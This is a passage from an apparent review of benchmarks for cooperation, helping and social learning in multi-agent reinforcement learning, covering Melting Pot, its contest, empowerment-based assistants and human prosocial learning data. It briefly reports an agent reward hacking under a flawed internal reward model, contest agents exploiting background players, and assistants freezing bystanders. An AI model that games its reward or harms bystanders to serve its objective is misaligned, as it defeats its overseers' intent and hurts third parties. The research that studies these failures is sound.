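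1. Researchers train a group of agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. The training algorithm may use the other agents' rewards and observations, but the agents will not have this information in the test.
2. They may not train on the scenarios, so their agents never meet the background players before the test.
3. For each scenario, the evaluator fills some places in the game with agents drawn at random from the focal population and the rest with background players.
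4. The agents play without any further learning. An agent with a memory can still adjust its behaviour during an episode.
5. The score is the average return of the focal players. With m focal players, it is (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m)/m.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background players. For example, a few visitors who eat apples and never clean might join a Clean Up group. This mode mainly tests whether the group keeps cooperating when a minority of players are strangers. In visitor mode, background players are the majority. A focal agent might join players who take turns cleaning, and it does well if it can infer this convention and follow it.

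Another mode, universalization, has no background players. The evaluator draws one focal agent and fills every place with copies of it to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

Drawing players at random penalises groups whose agents have learned fixed roles. Suppose seven agents have trained together in Clean Up so that two always clean and five always eat. If the evaluator draws seven players from this group, with repeats allowed, the chance of drawing no cleaners is (5/7)⁷, or about 9%. In universalization mode, the group always fails because it consists of either seven eaters, who soon run out of apples, or seven cleaners, who never eat any. In a game about chemical reactions, the average return of one of Leibo and colleagues' algorithms similarly fell from 238 in training to 1.5 in universalization mode.

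Leibo and colleagues justify this severity with the example of a self-driving car company. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it, so it cannot rely on a fixed division of labour between them.

Background players also make it practical to create so many tests. Designing a new physical environment takes about as much work as designing a computer game, but designers can create a new test in an existing environment by changing the background players. The designers first decide how a background player should behave, for instance by cleaning only while others are cleaning. They train it with rewards for particular events in the game and, for more complicated behaviour, use a short script to switch between the skills it has learned. Finally, they watch it play 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't do what they intended.

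### What the score leaves out

The score excludes the background players' returns. Suppose one focal agent joins six background players who cooperate, in a game where everyone gets 100 if the focal agent cooperates too. If it exploits them instead, it gets 300 and they get 50 each. Its score rises from 100 to 300, although the group's total falls from 700 to 600.

Agapiou and colleagues explain that many otherwise sensible measures don't work across the whole suite. For example, the total return of all players is always zero in purely competitive games. Both versions therefore recommend the background players' average return and the equality of their returns as secondary measures, partly because these players may stand in for the people a deployed agent would affect.

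The main score thus measures how well an agent does for itself among strangers. Researchers also need the background returns to tell whether a prosocial agent benefits those strangers.

### Individual and common reward in the 2021 baselines

Leibo and colleagues trained three baseline algorithms: A3C, an established policy-gradient method; V-MPO, then among the best methods for single agents; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. They trained each once on individual reward and, except in purely competitive games, once on the group's average return, which is the same as common reward and which they call "prosocial". Since the network, the game and the billion steps of training stayed the same, this is a direct comparison of a simple prosocial learner with one trained on individual reward.

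These are the average returns per agent for V-MPO, which had the best overall score of the three. The test columns show raw returns averaged over the scenarios with background players.

| Game | Training, individual reward | Training, common reward | Test, individual reward | Test, common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 189 | 110 | 208 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 16 | 66 | 16 | 19 |
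| Commons Harvest: Partnership | 21 | 45 | 42 | 33 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 99 | 26 | 90 | 16 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7 | 19 | 17 | 8 |
| Chicken | 13 | 22 | 27 | 16 |
| Stag Hunt | 27 | 25 | 28 | 16 |
| Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles | 186 | 74 | 121 | 33 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, agents trained with a common reward did clearly better in training but clearly worse with strangers. This was true for both A3C and OPRE. Choosing a method by training scores alone would therefore have lowered the agents' own returns with strangers. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents learn only cooperative strategies when they train together, so defectors can exploit them in the test.

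That is probably not the whole explanation. According to a later list of the scenarios, the first Prisoner's Dilemma test places the agents as visitors among unconditional cooperators, who never exploit anyone. In that test, V-MPO agents with individual reward scored 21, while those with a common reward scored only 6, compared with 19 among themselves. Perhaps the prosocial agents depended on their training partners' habits, such as who starts an interaction. They may also have learned to leave some of the work to others.

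In Commons Harvest: Closed and the chemistry game, agents trained with common reward were already far behind during training. These results are therefore evidence that the agents failed to learn the games, but only weak evidence about how well they cope with strangers. Leibo and colleagues mention credit assignment and lazy agents as possible reasons for the failure.

Agents trained with common reward generally did better in Clean Up, where only the prosocial variants learned policies significantly better than random. As in SocialJax, selfish agents earned nothing in training, and the lack of practice seems to have hurt them even when free-riding was easy. When placed with an altruistic population that cleans the river, A3C agents scored 92 if trained with individual reward and 380 if trained with common reward. An agent trained on that scenario scored 723, so neither came close to making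 full use of the free cleaning. V-MPO had a smaller gap in the same direction, but OPRE scored higher with individual reward (331) than with common reward (291).

Averaged over the suite, the selfish agents scored higher than the prosocial ones. But background players earned more on average when they played with the prosocial agents. The main exceptions were the chemistry games and a cooking game, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task well enough to be useful partners. In Chicken, the background players' returns rose a great deal but became slightly less equal, probably because only some of them found a prosocial agent to take advantage of.

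The experiment provides limited evidence about prosocial learning in general. The researchers trained each algorithm only once per game, so a single unlucky run could account for any one entry in the table. They also tested only full sharing of rewards and trained prosocial agents only with other prosocial agents. Training with varied partners, as in Weis and colleagues' experiment, might teach prosocial agents to protect themselves. To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training partners, researchers would need to train agents with each kind of reward among both kinds of partner.

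### How the results changed in 2022

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the tests with the larger suite and three training runs per algorithm and game. The prosocial variants again did worse overall but better in Clean Up, the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The last two results are surprising because common reward did worse in both games in the 2021 tests. The researchers had since changed the algorithms and their settings and added many scenarios, including two-player forms of both games, so it is hard to tell what caused the reversal.

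The ranking of the algorithms changed too. A3C, now in a modified form called ACB, went from last place to first, with V-MPO second and OPRE third. The researchers' main explanation is the addition to ACB of PopArt, a component that keeps learning stable when rewards vary greatly in size. V-MPO already had PopArt in 2021. If one such component can move a method from last to first, a comparison of prosocial and selfish learners is fair only when both have the same components.

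Agapiou and colleagues say that they did not tune each method carefully and that their results are only a rough guide to what standard methods achieve. Both sets of baselines are best treated as historical results.

The summary scores need careful interpretation because they rescale returns in each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The agents include one that acts at random, which should mark the bottom of the scale, and an "exploiter" trained directly on the scenario, which should mark the top. In Coins, the random agent does so badly that all the others appear to do well. For example, if the random agent gets −100 and the best agent gets 5, an agent with a return of 0 scores 100/105, or about 0.95. None of the baselines had learned to cooperate in Coins, despite their high scores.

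In one cooking scenario, the random agent did better than all the others because it kept out of the way of the skilled background cooks. The exploiter's score is also not always a reliable upper bound. In one Clean Up scenario, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, which makes the baselines' scores look higher than they should.

Not every algorithm tested on Melting Pot has played with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports results on four of the games with one summed reward for all agents, and deliberately leaves out the test scenarios, so its results measure cooperation between agents that trained together. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) does keep the division between learners and pre-trained partners.

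### The Melting Pot Contest

In 2023, a public contest drew entrants who tried to get high scores by unusual means, which nobody had done in the baseline experiments. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Melting Pot Contest*. The organisers wanted to encourage "cooperative intelligence", which they define as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many other agents.

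Entrants had to submit agents for four substrates: Clean Up, Territory: Rooms, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and a 16-player game called Allelopathic Harvest. Berries in Allelopathic Harvest are red, green or blue, and each colour ripens faster the more berries of that colour there are. Everyone would benefit if all players planted the same colour, but some prefer to eat red berries and others green, and all would rather eat than plant.

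The background players included altruists, free-riders and aggressors. Others were "grim" reciprocators, which cooperate until someone has defected against them a certain number of times and then defect for the rest of the episode.

The contest had three phases:

- During development, 73 teams tested their agents on 22 public scenarios.
- In a ten-day practice phase, teams received scores on 12 held-out scenarios and could still change their agents.
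- For the final, 23 teams chose up to three entries each. The organisers ran these on 51 held-out scenarios, usually for 80 episodes per scenario, and ranked each team by its best entry.

The 51 scenarios in the final included the 12 practice scenarios, so entrants had already received some feedback on almost a quarter of the final test. But they never had access to the background players themselves.

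Eight of the 23 teams beat the best baseline. The winning team wrote a separate policy by hand for each substrate, without using any learning, and improved each policy by watching how it performed.

In Clean Up, the winning agents first line up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners, and any others at the wall only eat apples. A cleaner switches to eating if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps or if it sees enough other players in the water, so the winning agents leave the cleaning to strangers who are willing to do it.

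In Territory: Rooms, the same team's agents start with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treat any neighbour that does not perform it as a stranger. They then claim walls and attack any background player they can reach from outside its range.

Other teams also looked for ways to recognise their own agents. In one video from the contest, two focal agents kill the only background player and then divide the territory between themselves. Trivedi and colleagues found that entries with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns, and that this was worst for hand-written policies. By the organisers' definition, such agents achieve their goals but do not promote social welfare, and the contest's score measured only how well agents achieved their goals.

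The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not considered hand-written agents. The top two teams did extremely well on a few substrates and badly on others. In hindsight, the organisers would have ranked the entries on each substrate separately, used several measures of welfare and made the final scenarios more varied. To check whether a few extreme episodes had decided the ranking, they discarded the top and bottom quarters of the episodes. The order stayed the same, although the teams were closer together.

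Some entries used prosocial rewards. One team trained with VDN on the sum of all the agents' rewards. Another, MeltingTeam, gave each agent the group's average reward in Clean Up, plus a smaller bonus for cleaning. It also gave some agents random "personas" for an episode, so that an agent might gain from the group's success in one episode and lose from it in the next. This provides varied partners with little extra computation and without training on the test. But both teams also used rewards or strategies designed by hand for particular games, so their rankings are weak evidence about the effect of prosocial rewards alone.

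*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest that applies the basic test to agents built on language models.

### Inferring abilities from the contest scores

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether each entry did well by cooperating, which an average over 51 scenarios does not show. In *Beyond the high score*, they compared each entry's scores in scenarios that call for a particular form of cooperation with its scores in scenarios that do not.

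The organisers had marked each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 "demands", such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues found that partner choice, time pressure and ostracism occurred in exactly the same scenarios out of the 51, as did teaching and sanctioning. They removed the duplicates, which left 13 demands, and then kept only those associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: prosocial behaviour towards newcomers, being a visitor, time pressure, convention-following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

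They used a type of model called a measurement layout, which infers a system's abilities from its results on tasks with known demands. They fitted a separate model to each entry. It has an ability θ for each of the seven demands and a single base chance ρ, all between 0 and 1. For each demand j in a scenario, the model uses

λⱼ = θⱼ if the demand is present, and λⱼ = ρ if it is absent

and the expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the product λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇.

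Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95, and a scenario demands convention-following, where its ability is 0.9, and reciprocity, where its ability is 0.5. The other five demands are absent. The expected score is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.45 × 0.774 ≈ 0.35

Because the model multiplies ability scores, a strong ability cannot make up for a weak one. If the entry's reciprocity were 0.1, its expected score would be below 0.08 even if it followed conventions perfectly.

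The researchers describe ρ as the chance of success when no demands are present, but this formula gives an expected score of ρ⁷ in that scenario. For the entry in the example, that is 0.70 rather than 0.95. Small differences in ρ therefore affect the expected score more than they seem to.

To fit the model, Tešić and colleagues averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 16 scores per scenario for most entries and 4 for the eight weaker entries that played only 20 episodes. Their Bayesian method starts by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each ability, then narrows the range according to how well each value accounts for the scores.

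### What the ability profiles show

Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did better where none of the seven demands was present. Some lower-scoring entries showed more reciprocity and convention-following than some of the leaders, and some were better with newcomers. Entries differed little in teaching, forgiveness or handling time pressure.

The winning team's best entry had a base chance of 0.84 and a reciprocity of 0.42. An entry from another team, listed as number 17, had a slightly lower base chance of 0.81 but a reciprocity of 0.83. The uncertainty ranges for reciprocity, 0.38 to 0.45 and 0.76 to 0.91, are far apart. From the unrounded estimates, one can calculate what the model expects of each:

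| Entry | No demand present | Only reciprocity demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Entry 17 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The winner has a higher expected score than entry 17 when the scenario makes no demands, but its score halves when the scenario requires reciprocity, while entry 17's barely changes. Their ranking therefore depends partly on how many reciprocity scenarios the organisers included.

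Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams, including some that used learning, may have specialised in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage. This is plausible, but as they also note, a high base chance could come from general skill, such as finding resources quickly and avoiding attacks. We cannot tell from the profiles alone whether a team neglected cooperation on purpose or was good at everything else.

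Because the winner's rules were written by hand, its estimates can be checked against its actual policy, which is rarely possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its agents head for the resources that stand for defection whenever they can see any, whatever their partners have done. This fits the low estimate for reciprocity. But the estimate for forgiveness is 0.80, although its authors' description contains no rule for forgiving. In the model, "forgiveness" means only that scores hold up in scenarios that the organisers marked as requiring it, and an agent may manage this without forgiving.

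### Limits of the ability estimates

Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, so their estimates are imprecise. The winner's estimate for teaching, for example, ranges from 0.61 to 0.93. The entries may therefore show no difference in teaching or forgiveness because there is too little data. Teaching and sanctioning always occurred together, so it is impossible to tell which of them the "teaching" ability refers to.

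The seven abilities are also not a full list of what cooperation requires. The researchers would have dropped any demand that nearly all the entries met easily, because it would not have lowered scores. The remaining set therefore leans towards what was difficult for these entries.

The model also leaves out the substrate. If most scenarios that require reciprocity come from one game, an entry that plays that game badly will appear to lack reciprocity. Trivedi and colleagues included the substrates in their own analysis and found that the winner was especially weak in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The winner's written rules suggest that this weakness was a real lack of reciprocity, but a learned network has no such rules to check.

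The demands predicted scores poorly for several entries, so the researchers interpreted an entry's ability profile only if the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in its scores (R² above 0.25). This modest threshold can still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Two more flexible prediction methods were slightly more accurate, but they do not produce ability profiles.

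The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how well the method predicts scores in new scenarios. Tešić and colleagues held back a fifth of the score blocks for testing, but apparently drew them from the whole pool, in which each scenario had up to 16 blocks. Nearly every scenario in the test data would then also have been in the training data. A stricter test would be to hold back whole scenarios and predict an entry's scores in them from the scenarios' demands alone.

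## Tests of helping and of learning from others

In a social dilemma, cooperating can eventually increase an agent's own reward. An agent that cleans in Clean Up may later eat some of the apples, so its cleaning is weak evidence that it takes account of anyone else's reward. Other tests avoid this problem by giving the helper no share of what it helps another agent get, so an ordinary reinforcement learner has no reason to help. Researchers have also built tests of social learning, in which an agent learns a skill by watching another. Both kinds of test require an agent to respond to another agent, but a completely selfish agent can do very well on tests of social learning.

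### When the reward for helping stops

The simplest way to make an agent help is to reward it for helping, but it may stop helping when the rewards stop. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this problem with a learner and a caregiver. The caregiver's only role is to give the learner "social" rewards for a time and then leave.

The first game has only one player. The learner moves around a 5 × 5 grid with three randomly placed blocks and a green square, and an episode lasts 20 steps. Each move forward carries a penalty of 0.045, while turning carries none. When the learner reaches the square, the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 and the game generates a new grid. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes.

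An ordinary PPO learner mastered the task while the caregiver was present, but its performance quickly fell to zero once the caregiver was gone. Reaching a square four moves away is worth 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 with the caregiver present and −0.18 without, so the best policy in the caregiver's absence is to stop moving forward.

The second learner also has an internal social reward (ISR) model. This is a separate network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the current state and action. The learner maximises

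U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

where R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s the caregiver's reward and R_i the ISR model's prediction. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. Across ten training runs, this learner went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The ISR model is useful only if the agent needs to keep learning after the caregiver leaves, because in familiar grids a designer could get the same result by freezing the ordinary learner's policy at that point. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore trained agents in grids with one block, removed the caregiver after 6,000 episodes, and gave the agents another 6,000 episodes in grids with five blocks. They compared the ISR learner with a frozen policy and with an "oracle" that still received the caregiver's real rewards. They scored each by the total reward the caregiver would have given over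 100 new episodes.

The ISR learner scored significantly higher than the frozen policy (p < 0.05) and did not differ significantly from the oracle (p = 0.32). On a set of hand-designed grids, it beat the frozen policy on all but one, where every agent did about as well as possible, and again did not differ significantly from the oracle (p = 0.27). With ten runs, these results don't establish that the learner and the oracle are equally good. The gain over the frozen policy fits the researchers' reasoning that a reward model may handle new grids sooner than a policy does, because it only has to evaluate one action at a time, not plan a whole route.

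They also tested a poor ISR model, trained on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent engaged in reward hacking, and its internal reward went up while the number of squares it reached went down. In one example, it went round in loops that the model mistakenly rewarded.

In the last experiment, which tests helping, the caregiver now rewards the learner when another player reaches the green square. A boulder blocks that player's only path. The other player heads for the square whenever there is a path and otherwise stands still, while the learner can pick up the boulder and put it down elsewhere. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the learner without an ISR model stopped helping, while the learner with one continued to clear the path in new grids.

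Chance probably doesn't explain the result, because the other player cannot reach the square unless the learner moves the boulder, and the learner without an ISR model had the same training and the same opportunities to move it by accident. But both agents first learned to help from a reward that depended on another player's success, so the experiment tests whether prosocial behaviour lasts, not whether a prosocial reward produces more help than a selfish one. The comparisons with a frozen policy and an oracle come from the one-player game, so they don't measure how well the helper would adapt to harder boulder puzzles.

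It is also unclear what the helper has learned to value. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the caregiver had rewarded the learner for moving the boulder, which might seem more natural, the learner would have treated moving boulders as the goal. Researchers could check for this by putting the boulder where it blocks nobody.

### Helping without knowing the goal

The caregiver in these experiments knows what the other player wants. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) asked whether an agent could help without this knowledge in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They trained a helper to increase the options of another agent, the leader. They reasoned that most goals are easier to reach from a position with many options, although this may not hold for a particular goal.

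They measure the leader's options, or "choice", in three ways:

- **Discrete choice** is the number of different states the leader can reach in n steps.
- **Entropic choice** is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which also takes account of how likely each state is.
- **Immediate choice** is the entropy of the leader's next action. If the leader is equally likely to take any of four actions, this is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If it is certain to take one of them, it is 0.

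In the door test, the leader can reach an apple only through a door, which stays open only while the helper stands on a distant switch. The leader has already learned to go for the apple and its policy no longer changes, so the outcome depends on the helper. The helper learned to hold the door open only if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards.

A second test checks whether the helper does harm. The door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead end, so the helper only needs to stay out of the way. Some short-sighted helpers stood at the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader has few options in a dead end. Helpers that looked further ahead and gave later rewards a high weight succeeded in both tests. However, a designer who chooses these settings by checking whether the leader gets its apple is using knowledge of the leader's goal, which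 the method is supposed to do without. An older method based on a related measure was even more sensitive to its settings. Of the look-ahead lengths from 1 to 12, only 2 led it both to open the door and to stay out of the way.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained a helper on the leader's true reward, a control needed to interpret failures. If both this helper and the option-maximising helper fail, the task may be too hard to learn, but if only the option-maximising helper fails, its objective is the likely cause. The helper trained on the true reward always succeeded in the door and dead-end tests.

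Three larger tests used the same control:

- **Foraging.** Two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it, and only the leader gets a reward. A leader with a partner that acted at random got just 4% of the maximum reward, so accidental help counts for little here. The option-maximising helper did about as well as the one trained on the leader's reward, and far better than a random partner or one trained only to explore.
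- **Tag.** Three helpers protect a leader from pursuers. Helpers might get in the pursuers' way by accident, so the researchers also ran the game with no helpers, with random ones, and with ones trained only to stay within the boundary. The option-maximising helpers did better than all of these.
- **Sharing resources.** The helper hands out three types of resource to two consumers, each of which wants only two of the types. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper acted at random, 8% when it knew their rewards, and 7–8% when it maximised their choice.

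In tag, helpers trained to maximise the leader's options did better than those trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the options gave the helpers more to learn from, because they change constantly, while the reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches the leader. Training on the leader's reward is therefore a useful reference but not an upper limit on what a helper can achieve.

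The foraging and tag helpers had an advantage that a real-world helper would lack. The researchers computed immediate choice from the leader's actual policy instead of making the helper estimate that policy from observation. Because the policy was trained on the leader's goal, it may also have contained some information about that goal.

Later work mostly uses empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine where it ends up. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that maximising a person's empowerment may conflict with a goal that requires giving up other options, as with the apple in the dead end. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models, which learn to write the predictable parts of a text and leave the important decisions to the user.

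### Harm to bystanders

Helping one agent may make things worse for another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this in 5 × 5 grids with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and the assistant can move boxes that block their way. The assistant learns either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Its reward does not include the bystander's interests.

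The researchers define empowerment as the mutual information between an agent's actions and its state three steps later. As a simplified example, if a bystander chooses at random between four actions that lead to four different squares, the mutual information is 2 bits. If someone freezes the bystander in place, all four actions lead to the same square and the mutual information is 0. The researchers count a bystander as disempowered if its total empowerment over an episode, with later steps discounted, is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

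These are the percentages of layouts in which this happened, with 100 layouts for each type of assistant:

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the last row, the assistant's objective makes a very large difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to stop them. The other assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already allows for those movements.

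However, the percentages are relative to a random assistant, which sometimes helps by accident. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box. An assistant that moves boxes at random may eventually free it, whereas a trained one leaves the box in place because freeing the bystander does nothing for the user. This counts as disempowerment, although the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant. Comparing the trained assistant with one that does nothing would distinguish active harm from a failure to help.

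Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, this one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly, so a test that scores only the user would favour the assistant that ignores the bystander.

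### Learning from an expert in view

In social-learning tests, the other agent is a source of information. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) introduces a game called Goal Cycle, in which agents must visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order. An agent receives a reward of 1 for the first tile and for each later tile visited in the right order, and loses 1.5 for a tile visited out of order. Experts play in the same grid for their own rewards, which the learner does not share.

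Agents trained alone learned to visit one tile and stop, and so did ordinary PPO agents trained beside experts. Ndousse and colleagues explain that a policy-gradient update multiplies each change by the reward that followed, so an agent that gets no reward learns nothing from watching an expert. They therefore gave some agents the extra task of predicting their next observation, which requires anticipating what the expert will do. Most of these agents scored higher than the experts. Agents that had the prediction task but trained alone still failed.

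An agent that scores well alongside an expert may depend on that expert. In one run, an agent first learned to solve the game alone, but after about 500,000 episodes it came to rely on experts and its solo performance declined. When the researchers changed its training to 75% solo episodes and 25% episodes with experts, it did well both alone and with experts, and its solo performance was better than that of agents trained only alone. They did this with only one agent, so it is uncertain how reliably the mixture works.

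The researchers also placed trained agents in a four-tile version of the game, a maze and a set of four rooms, with new experts in each. The social learners did much better than agents trained alone or to imitate recorded experts. In the four-tile game, the original three-tile experts got large negative scores because they kept visiting tiles in the wrong order. Learning to use an expert's behaviour was thus more useful than learning one expert's solution.

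### Scoring what remains when the expert leaves

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, moved the game into a 3D world and introduced a score for how much an agent gains from an expert:

CT = ½·(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½·(A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. The three A terms are the agent's scores with the expert there throughout, with no expert, and with an expert that leaves halfway. If the expert scores 20 and the agent gets nothing alone, there are two instructive cases:

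- An agent that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20 and then 10, which gives a CT of 0.75.
- An agent that continues perfectly after the expert leaves scores 20 both times, which gives a CT of 1.

An agent that scores 20 without help has a CT of 0. CT therefore measures how much an agent benefits from the expert, not how well the agent performs. In one of Bhoopchand and colleagues' training runs, CT rose to nearly 1 and then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to work out the order for itself.

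*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the work, mentions two other possible causes of a gain in the expert's presence. The agent may have memorised routes during training, or it may react to another player's presence without using any information from that player. The researchers ruled out memorised routes by testing agents in new worlds. To rule out a mere reaction, they made each order equally rewarding in both directions and had the expert demonstrate only one. Over 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction.

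The agent continued to do well for several 900-step trials after the expert left. An agent trained with the expert always present could not do this. But all the human demonstrations came from one member of the research team, so the results are weak evidence of how well the agent would learn from people in general.

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) applied the same score to a Minecraft-like game with 22 achievements, such as collecting coal and making tools. In the control condition, the experts were invisible but remained in the game, so the learner could still use the tools they left behind. Seeing the experts made no clear difference. CT was −0.056 ± 0.083 for ordinary IPPO and −0.010 ± 0.080 with the prediction task added.

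Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't benefit from social learning in this game. But learners that couldn't see the experts averaged 15.44 achievements, compared with 15.84 for the experts. Even a learner that matched the experts would have had a CT of only 0.4/15.84, or about 0.025, which is well within the margin of error. To find out whether agents can learn from experts in this game, researchers would need experts that score much higher than a solo learner.

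Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, show how the ranking of methods can change when an expert leaves. Their agents searched a grid for rewards beside an expert for ten episodes and then alone for ten more. Some learners tended to move towards the expert, while others raised the value they gave to any action they saw it take. All of them beat the solo learners while the expert was there. After it left, the learners that had raised the value of its actions stayed at the same level. Of those that had followed the expert, the ones that also learned a map of the grid went on improving and overtook all the others, while the ones without a map fell below even the comparable solo learner.

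Part of this collapse may be due to tuning. Keßler and colleagues tuned the solo learners on all twenty episodes, but chose most of the social learners' settings for their performance in the first ten. Those settings therefore suited episodes in which the expert was always present.

### Social learning by selfish agents

None of these social learners needs to value the expert's reward. The most successful agents in Goal Cycle waited while the expert tried out the tiles, then followed it once it had found the right order. They scored higher than the expert because they avoided the penalties it received for wrong guesses. Ndousse and colleagues call this a non-cooperative strategy. Bhoopchand and colleagues likewise describe cultural transmission as a skill that agents can learn "purely from individual reward" if there are knowledgeable players to learn from.

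The agent also copied the expert when it demonstrated a wrong order, and kept repeating the mistake after the expert had left. An agent that learns from others in this way may pick up selfish habits as readily as helpful ones, depending on whom it watches.

Selfish agents can also benefit others without any tendency to help. In Ye and colleagues' game, four agents that learned from scratch on individual reward used a crafting table built by another agent more than 90% of the time. Building a table earns a reward only the first time, so an agent that has already built one does better using the nearest table. A benchmark that counted how often agents benefit from each other's work would give this group a high score for helpfulness. Agents trained on a shared reward instead completed fewer achievements, probably because of the credit-assignment problem.

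A test of prosocial motivation has to make helping lower the helper's own reward, or at least not raise it, and has to vary whether anyone needs help. In Goal Cycle, for example, researchers could let an agent that knows the order of the tiles interrupt its own circuit to lead a newcomer round them. They could then compare how often it does this when the newcomer is lost, when the newcomer already knows the way, and when no newcomer is present. An agent trained only on its own reward should learn not to make the detour in any of these cases, however good it is at learning from experts.

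## Datasets of human behaviour

The agents tested so far mostly played with other agents. Researchers can use records of human behaviour to study which learning rule comes closest to how people learn when their choices affect someone else. They also use these records to build artificial partners that play roughly as a person would.

### The prosocial learning task

In the prosocial learning task used in psychology, a player repeatedly chooses between two symbols. One gives points 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the player has to learn by trial and error which is better. In some rounds the points become money for the player, in others they become money for a stranger, and in others they are worth nothing to anyone. The player never has to give up money to help the stranger, so the task measures how fast people learn to benefit someone else, not how much they would sacrifice.

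*Prosocial learning* distinguishes this kind of learning from vicarious learning, in which people watch someone else's choices and outcomes, much as the agents in Goal Cycle watched an expert. Here, players make every choice themselves and get the same information whoever receives the money.

The standard model keeps a value for each symbol and updates it after every choice:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

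The reward is 1 if the symbol pays and 0 if it doesn't. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves in response. Suppose symbol A starts at 0.5 and pays three times in a row. With α = 0.3, its value rises to 0.65, 0.755 and 0.829. With α = 0.1, it rises to only 0.55, 0.595 and 0.636.

A second formula turns values into choices:

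probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(value of A − value of B)/β))

β is the temperature, and a high β makes choices more random. If B is still at 0.5 and β is 0.25, the fast learner now chooses A with probability 0.79 and the slow learner with probability 0.63.

Nobody can observe α directly, so researchers look for the values that make a person's actual choices most probable. Suppose that, after three such wins for each recipient, a player chooses A for herself but B for the stranger. The probability of this pair of choices is:

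- 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.17, with α = 0.3 for both recipients
- 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.23, with α = 0.1 for both
- 0.79 × 0.37 ≈ 0.29, with α = 0.3 for herself and 0.1 for the stranger.

The third model fits best here, but a model with an extra learning rate can always fit at least as well as one without it. Researchers therefore penalise extra parameters when they compare models.

### Young and older adults

In 2021, researchers reported results on this task from 75 adults aged 18–36 and 77 aged 60–80. Each participant made 144 choices, 48 for each recipient. The researchers compared four models, and the best had a separate learning rate for each recipient but a single temperature. They had also simulated players from each model and confirmed that their method could identify which model produced the choices.

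Young adults learned faster for themselves than for the stranger. Older adults learned more slowly than young adults for themselves, but about as fast as young adults for the stranger. It is less certain whether older adults learned equally fast for themselves and the stranger, because the data hardly favoured either answer.

These differences are much clearer in the fitted learning rates than in the scores. Across both age groups, people picked the better symbol 75% of the time for themselves, 72% for the stranger and 70% for no one, and the gap between self and stranger could be due to chance. A benchmark that recorded only the points earned might miss the effect.

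Given the 70% for no one, people evidently learn which symbol earns points even when the points are worthless, so good performance for the stranger is not in itself evidence of concern for the stranger. Comparing learning for the stranger with learning for no one is more informative. Young adults learned about equally fast for both, while older adults learned faster for the stranger.

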